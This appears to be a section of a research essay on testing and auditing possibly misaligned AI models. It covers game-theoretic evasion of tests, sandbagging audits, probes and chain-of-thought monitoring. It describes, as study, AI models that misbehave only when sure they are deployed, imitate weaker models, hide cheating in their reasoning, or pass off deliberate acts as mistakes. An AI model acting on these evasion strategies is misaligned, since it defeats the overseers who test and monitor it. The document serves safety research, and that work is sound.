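### Testing as a game

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to study a misaligned model that chooses its behavior strategically. In one of their examples, a company runs N tests and deploys the model for 10,000 uses if it never misbehaves in them. The model cannot tell tests from real use, so it must choose one probability q of misbehaving on every input. Each harmful act in deployment is worth 1 to the model, while complying, or not being deployed, is worth nothing. It therefore chooses q to maximize

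(1 − q)ᴺ × 10,000q.

The first factor is its chance of passing the tests, and the second is the expected number of harmful acts if it passes. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − q = Nq, so the best choice is q = 1/(N + 1).

| Tests | Chance of misbehaving on each input | Chance of passing | Harmful acts in 10,000 uses, if deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5,000 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 39% | 909 |
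| 100 | 0.99% | 37% | 99 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 37% | 10 |

If a misaligned model misbehaves at a fixed rate of 1%, passing 1,000 tests lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to less than 0.005%. With the strategic model, passing lowers it only to 27%. Increasing the number of tests from 100 to 1,000 barely changes this probability, but a model that passes does 90% less harm. Blackwell's order would not capture most of this benefit, because it treats the loss from deploying a misaligned model as fixed.

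The solution is very sensitive to the model's preferences. Suppose that in deployment, misbehaving is worth 1 to the model and complying is worth u. The paper's formula implies that the model should never misbehave if u is at least 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, this holds even if complying is worth only a thousandth as much as misbehaving. The tests then never detect the model, but it does no harm. If complying is worth −1, the model should misbehave about half the time, and the tests are almost certain to catch it.

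More tests may not help if some inputs prove to the model that it is deployed. Kovařík and colleagues consider inputs that occasionally contain conclusive evidence of whether the model is being tested or deployed. Suppose 1% of deployment inputs contain such evidence and no test does. A misaligned model can then misbehave only when it sees this evidence, pass every test, and commit about 100 harmful acts in 10,000 uses. If it gains nothing by complying, this becomes its best strategy once there are 99 tests, and further tests neither catch it nor reduce the harm. With fewer tests, it would also sometimes misbehave on inputs without conclusive evidence, risking being caught.

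### What survives of Blackwell's order

When there are no other players, more information never makes a decision-maker worse off, because the decision-maker can ignore it. In a game, more information can make a player worse off, because others may act differently when they know the player has it.

Here is an invented example. A developer gains 1 by deploying an aligned model and nothing by withholding a model, and 10% of models are misaligned. A misaligned model can sabotage its work openly, which costs the developer 2 and is worth 2 to the model. It can also do so covertly, which costs the developer 10 and is worth only 1 to the model. With no test, the model prefers open sabotage. The developer should deploy, with an expected gain of

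0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 2 = 0.70.

Now the developer has a test that always reveals open sabotage but never covert sabotage. If the developer deployed every model that passed, misaligned models would switch to covert sabotage, and the expected result would be 0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10. In equilibrium, the developer withholds every model and gains nothing. The developer would do better by making a binding public promise to ignore the test.

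This cannot happen in a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the misaligned model in the example wanted only to hurt the developer, it would choose covert sabotage even without a test, and the test would leave the developer no worse off. More generally, the value of a zero-sum game to a player is the most that player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Extra information adds strategies without removing any, so this guarantee cannot fall.

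Marcin Pęski extended Blackwell's theorem to zero-sum games in *Comparison of Information Structures in Zero-Sum Games* (2008). His condition for one information structure to be better for a player in every such game involves garblings of both players' information. This matters for testing because a new suite can change what the model knows as well as what the developer knows. The new suite is at least as good for the developer in every zero-sum game if it gives the developer at least as much information as the old one and gives the model no more. A longer suite that is easier to recognize may not meet this condition.

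Testing is usually not a zero-sum game. In the model by Kovařík and colleagues, a deployment in which the AI complies is good for the evaluator and can also be good for the AI. A misaligned AI probably has some goal other than harming the developer, so the zero-sum assumption probably doesn't hold, and a more informative suite could in principle leave the developer worse off. The zero-sum case applies if the AI's only aim is to harm the developer, or if the developer wants a guarantee against every possible strategy, whatever the AI's goals. Blackwell's order therefore still ranks suites by what they can guarantee, as long as the AI learns no more from one than from another, but it may not rank them by how well they would work in practice.

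### Measuring how much awareness matters

To settle the dispute, researchers would need to vary recognition while keeping the task the same. Measuring recognition better would not be enough, because a model could recognize every test and still behave as it does in real use. Researchers could write two versions of each task, one as realistic as possible and one with obvious signs of a test, and assign them at random to models with known flaws and to clean models. They could ask questions after each run to check whether the versions differed in how recognizable they were. The results would give each suite's detection and false-alarm rates with and without recognition, which are needed to rank it.

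For a single model, it would take about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between misbehavior rates of 1% and 2%. Comparing runs in which the model mentions testing with runs in which it doesn't would be easier but less reliable. A crude scenario may be both easier to recognize as a test and more likely to elicit misbehavior, so the two groups of runs would differ in more than whether the model recognized the test.

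If a model misbehaves equally often in both versions of a test, that could mean that awareness doesn't matter, or that the model recognized both as tests. To find out which, developers would have to compare the rates with its behavior on the same kinds of task after release. If it misbehaves no more often in real use, they could use the measured error rates for those tasks without correcting for awareness. If it misbehaves more often, either the realistic version wasn't realistic enough or real use contains some other cue that the tests lacked.

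## Whether access to a model's internals adds information

Developers can examine a model's *internals* as well as its behavior. The internals include the weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and the activations, which are the values the model computes while it handles an input. *White-box* methods use internals, while *black-box* methods use only inputs and outputs. One common white-box tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect a feature such as deception from the activations. If a model recognizes a test and behaves well in it, its activations might still differ from those of an aligned model.

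### When the addition is strict

Behavior and internals together never rank below behavior alone in Blackwell's order, because anyone who has both can ignore the internals. The combination is strictly better exactly when, among models with the same behavioral record, internal readings are distributed differently for aligned and misaligned models. The readings then sometimes change the probability of misalignment, which leads to a better decision for some developer. If the distributions are the same, someone with only the behavioral record can simulate the readings by sampling from that shared distribution, so the real readings add no information about misalignment.

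Suppose a probe flags 50% of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones, while suite A flags 60% and 10%. The developer has a 10% prior on misalignment and loses 10 if it deploys a misaligned model and 1 if it delays an aligned one. If the probe's and suite's results are independent given whether the model is misaligned, adding the probe to suite A lowers the expected loss from 0.49 to 0.33. A second independent run of suite A would also lower it to 0.33, so access to internals has no special value in this case.

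Internals do have special value when behavior doesn't distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones. If every misaligned model behaves perfectly in the tests, the expected loss stays at 0.90 however many runs are added, but the same probe lowers it to 0.545. The deficiency of the behavioral record relative to the record with the probe is then half of 0.50 − 0.05, or 0.225.

A complete copy of a fixed model's weights is at least as informative as any record of its behavior, because the weights determine how likely the model is to give each reply to each input. But the obvious way to get those replies is to run the model, which is more behavioral testing. Blackwell's order ignores the effort needed to read internals, which is the main difficulty. The dispute is over whether evaluators can learn something from internals that they could not learn from behavior with less effort.

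### Evaluating the developer's understanding

In 2023, Hubinger argued that safety standards should test how well developers understand their models. Checking for deception means competing with a capable model that is trying to avoid detection. Preventing deception from arising in training doesn't necessarily involve such a contest, so checking could be harder. Hubinger worried that if black-box audits became the accepted safety standard, companies would have little reason to do the work that keeps models from deceiving people.

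Under his proposal, a developer would have to show that it knows what kind of model its training produced and why. The requirement would become stricter as models became more capable. Behavioral tests would continue alongside it, partly because they might catch an early deceptive model that researchers could then study.

Knowledge of how training shapes models could change the prior probability of misalignment, which matters most for misaligned models that always behave perfectly in tests. The right decision for one developer described earlier depended on whether the prior probability of such a model was 0.5% or 2%. This knowledge would be valuable if the developer could use it to determine which figure is right.

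Hubinger himself raised the main objection, which is that nobody knows how a developer could prove it understands a model. He considered several existing methods and found each insufficient. One is *causal scrubbing*, which replaces the parts of a computation that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the behavior stays the same. But an explanation that treats the whole model as relevant passes this test trivially.

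Another method is to remove an unwanted behavior by taking examples out of the training data instead of adding corrective ones. Success would show that the developer knew where the behavior came from, but retraining a frontier model would be extremely expensive. A third is to have developers predict the model's behavior, although they can do this well by extrapolating from past behavior without knowing how the model works. The fourth is to have auditors look for a flaw that someone else has planted. Researchers have since run several such audits.

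### What another observer can add

Mahran describes each observer by the situations it can tell apart. A group of observers can tell two situations apart if at least one member can, so a new observer adds information only if it can tell apart a pair that none of the others can.

For example, suite A can distinguish openly misaligned models from aligned ones, but it can't distinguish aligned models from evasive ones. By Mahran's criterion, another suite with the same blind spot adds no information, however sophisticated it is, but a probe that recognizes only evasive models does, even if it is useless for every other purpose.

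The criterion applies to observers without noise. Real suites make random errors, so a second run of suite A helps even though it separates no new pair of states. For noisy observers, the condition from Blackwell's theorem is that the new readings must still depend on the state after the evaluator has accounted for the old ones. Mahran's criterion is still a good guide to which states remain merged after unlimited repetition has averaged out the random errors.

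Mahran also proves that a model may represent two inputs differently even when a probe detects no difference between them. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model must represent them differently. But matching readings guarantee matching representations only if the probe discards no part of the representation. Suppose a model represents a test as the pair of numbers (1, 0) and real use as (0, 1), and a probe reads only the sum. The probe gives 1 both times, although the model distinguishes the two situations.

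A null result can be evidence. If a probe flags half of misaligned models and 5% of aligned ones, the absence of a flag roughly halves the odds that a model is misaligned. But if the probe never detects a certain kind of misalignment, the odds of that kind stay almost unchanged.

### How sample size depends on a probe's quality

Srivastava, whose lower bounds limit what black-box testers can learn about rare triggers, also analyzes an evaluator with a probe. The probe tries to detect trigger inputs, on which the model misbehaves. Let α₁ be the probability that it fires on a trigger and α₀ the probability that it does not fire on any other input. Its quality is

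γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1.

A perfect probe has a quality of 1, and a probe that fires at random has a quality of 0. This quality is also the total variation distance between the probe's readings on triggers and on other inputs.

If a share p of deployment inputs are triggers, the probe fires on a share

q = α₁p + (1 − α₀)(1 − p) = γp + (1 − α₀).

An evaluator who runs the probe on m deployment inputs, and sees it fire on a share q̂ of them, can solve this equation to estimate p:

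p̂ = (q̂ − (1 − α₀)) / γ.

The variance of q̂ is q(1 − q)/m, which is at most 1/(4m). Dividing by γ multiplies the variance by 1/γ², so

Var(p̂) ≤ 1/(4mγ²).

Using 1/(4γ²s²) inputs keeps the standard error at or below s. For a standard error of at most one percentage point, this is about 3,900 inputs when γ is 0.8, 15,600 when it is 0.4 and 250,000 when it is 0.1.

Rare triggers require many more inputs. Suppose one deployment input in 10,000 is a trigger, and the probe fires on 90% of triggers and 1% of other inputs. Nearly all of its alarms are false. The expected excess of alarms reaches two standard errors only after about 5 million inputs, although 30,000 inputs would have a 95% chance of including at least one trigger.

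The derivation assumes that the evaluator knows α₀ and α₁. If the probe fires on 3% of harmless inputs but the evaluator believes the rate is 1%, the estimate for a model with no triggers will be about 2.2%, and testing more inputs will not correct the error. Measuring these rates requires examples of known triggers. In practice, those examples come from model organisms, whose planted flaws may not resemble natural ones.

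Srivastava also gives a sample size for estimating the average loss in deployment to within ε with probability at least 1 − η:

m ≥ (18 / γ²ε²) × ln(12/η).

The proof contains an error. It corrects the average losses on inputs where the probe did and did not fire, but the correction is biased in general. Suppose 10% of inputs are triggers, the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere, and α₀ and α₁ are both 0.9. The corrected estimate of the loss on triggers should be 1, but it is 0.56. Using total losses instead of averages removes the bias, but the probe then cancels out of the formula, leaving only the average of the observed losses.

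Srivastava's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access to internals, because the white-box evaluator may also use deployment inputs, while the passive black-box tester may use only test inputs. A black-box tester with 738 random deployment inputs could estimate the average loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence just by observing the harm. The probe is useful when the evaluator has deployment inputs but cannot observe the harm, for instance because it appears only months later. The bound doesn't show that access to internals can replace knowledge of the conditions in which people will use the model.

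### Audits with different levels of access

In an *auditing game*, one team plants a flaw in a model and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting errors in its reward, and to conceal that objective. Three of four blinded teams found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues note. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model.

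This is weak evidence that access to internals helps. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that the one team to fail was the team with chat access. The successful teams could also search the training data, which might have been enough for them to succeed without the weights.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the auditors' task harder by including benign models designed to look suspicious. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and partner organizations prepared three benign models and two sandbagging models, which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The red team could give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbagging models.

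In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and applying deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three benign ones. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers. It found the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

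Black-box methods missed models that the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model's answers. This is a practical case of the imitation that Mahran's emulation theorem describes. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. However, the double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team found their output hard to interpret and calibrate.

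Fine-tuning was the most effective method. One correct example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. But training also improved some benign models, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. For the reason Hubinger gives, fine-tuning can reveal hidden abilities but not hidden misalignment.

Because the red team designed the models to defeat the auditors, the results may be too pessimistic about sandbagging that arises by accident. But Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to restore. The study used too few models, and only one blue team, to provide reliable error rates.

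Access to weights can be useful even to someone who can't interpret them. Mahran discusses experiments by Tice and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to models' weights. Noise normally lowers a model's score, but it can raise the score by disrupting deliberate underperformance. When the models were told to underperform, noise significantly raised the score in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method after their game ended. They found it promising but had no strong evidence that it would have changed the result.

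AuditBench is the largest of these comparisons. Its investigator agent could always chat with the model. Some of the agent's other tools required control over the format of the model's input but no access to the model's internals. One is *prefilling*, where the agent writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Runs that found the behavior |
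|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Control over the input format | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with another model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best results came from black-box tools that tried many prompts automatically. White-box tools helped only with some organisms. With the weaker training against confession, adding a white-box tool raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for organisms that had learned their behavior from documents, but made almost no difference for those that had learned it from conversations. With the stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 points for organisms trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

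With chat alone, the agent succeeded in only one of 16 runs on an organism that opposes AI regulation. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations into features that people can label, revealed features related to AI governance, and the agent then succeeded in eight runs. But with automated prefilling, it succeeded in 15.

Another behavior was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped uncover it, but having the model write the user's side of the conversation did, because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. In a third case, the organism cheated on coding tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never found the cheating.

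As with Petri's transcripts, the declines show that the agent used its tools badly, and the internals may still have contained useful information. For example, altering activations to increase honesty often made model organisms confess to misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

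Two features of AuditBench make it hard to generalize from these results. The model organisms all show their behavior when given suitable prompts, so the benchmark does not cover flaws that appear in no behavioral test, where access to internals should matter most. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make planted flaws easier than natural ones to find with white-box tools.

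### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This *chain of thought* falls between behavior and internals. The model produces it as text, but it may reveal intentions that the final answer does not. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile opportunity for oversight.

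Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out when written reasoning can help. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property that a monitor wants to detect, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. The gain from the reasoning is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees X and Z minus that of the best one that sees only X. They prove that

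0 ≤ gain ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

where I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning provides about the property once the prompt is known. If it is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 20 percentage points.

The reasoning must also provide some information about the output, since the property depends on the reasoning only through the output. This is not sufficient, because reasoning can reveal which programming language a model will use without showing whether the program cheats.

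The theorem compares reading the reasoning with reading only the prompt, so it doesn't show that reasoning adds anything to a full behavioral record. Under its assumptions, someone who sees the output and can recognize cheating doesn't need the reasoning. Reasoning is useful in that setting if it arrives before the output, or if the cheating is hard to recognize. The requirement is stricter for a hidden disposition. Among models that gave the same answers to the same prompts, the reasoning must still have different distributions for aligned and misaligned models.

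A practical monitor can fall short of the best possible one for two reasons. It may misinterpret what the reasoning implies about the output, which Anwar and colleagues call the *information gap*, or it may misjudge whether an output has the property being monitored, which they call *elicitation error*. In theory, using a model as its own monitor removes the information gap, but a misaligned model may have an incentive to give false verdicts about itself.

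Training can also make a model's reasoning less useful. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model on math problems in which any negative answer earned full marks, and penalized it when a monitor detected signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give a false answer. Adding a reward for reasoning that was informative about the output reduced the problem. In other experiments, reasoning could become misleading even without training pressure on it.

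Mahran's theory explains why an evaluator should compare a model's written reasoning with other records. The model controls its reasoning but may not control other records, such as a system log. If an evaluator checks them for consistency, the model can hide a difference in what it did or intended only if the difference appears in no record outside its control. For example, if an agent deletes a file and writes that it only read it, the log shows the deletion. But if the agent deletes the file on purpose and writes that it was a mistake, the log is the same as it would be for a real mistake. Probes can help with such cases as long as the model cannot shape the activations they read.

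Current models have only partial control over their reasoning. In an experiment that Mahran cites, researchers instructed models to underperform and had a monitor read their reasoning and answers. The monitor missed 2–6% of successful attempts when the models did not know they were being monitored, and 16–36% when they knew and tried to hide the attempt.

Models' lack of control over their chains of thought may not last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated it as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that better pretraining and some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase their control over what they write. It concluded that models will become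 harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from pre-release tests of frontier models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected. An error rate measured on one generation's reasoning may therefore underestimate the error rate for the next.

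### Testing whether internals help

Pairs of models with matching behavioral records but different training, proposed earlier for testing forecasters, would also directly test whether internals add information. Auditors would receive both models' weights and their shared behavioral record, then predict which model will misbehave more in new situations that the researchers have kept secret. If the auditors were right more often than chance, the internals would contain information that the behavioral record lacks. Both models should have had similar amounts of fine-tuning, because otherwise the auditors might detect only the traces it leaves.

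A failure would be harder to interpret. It could mean that the internals contain no useful information or that the auditors' tools discarded the information that was there. Repeating the test with models whose hidden difference is known would show whether the tools can find such a difference.

To learn whether access to a model's internals justifies the resources it takes, researchers would have to randomly assign auditors to different levels of access and give them all the same budget. The black-box group could use its budget for more prompts, which was the most successful approach in AuditBench. Written reasoning and training data should each be a separate level of access; the 2025 audit combined training data with weights. Some of the models should have odd but harmless habits and no hidden misalignment, so that the study measures false alarms as well as detections.

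With separate samples, such a study would need about 860 independent audits at each level of access to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 40.2% and 46.9%. For that group of organisms, AuditBench had 224 runs with chat alone, and these were not independent because they came from only 14 models.
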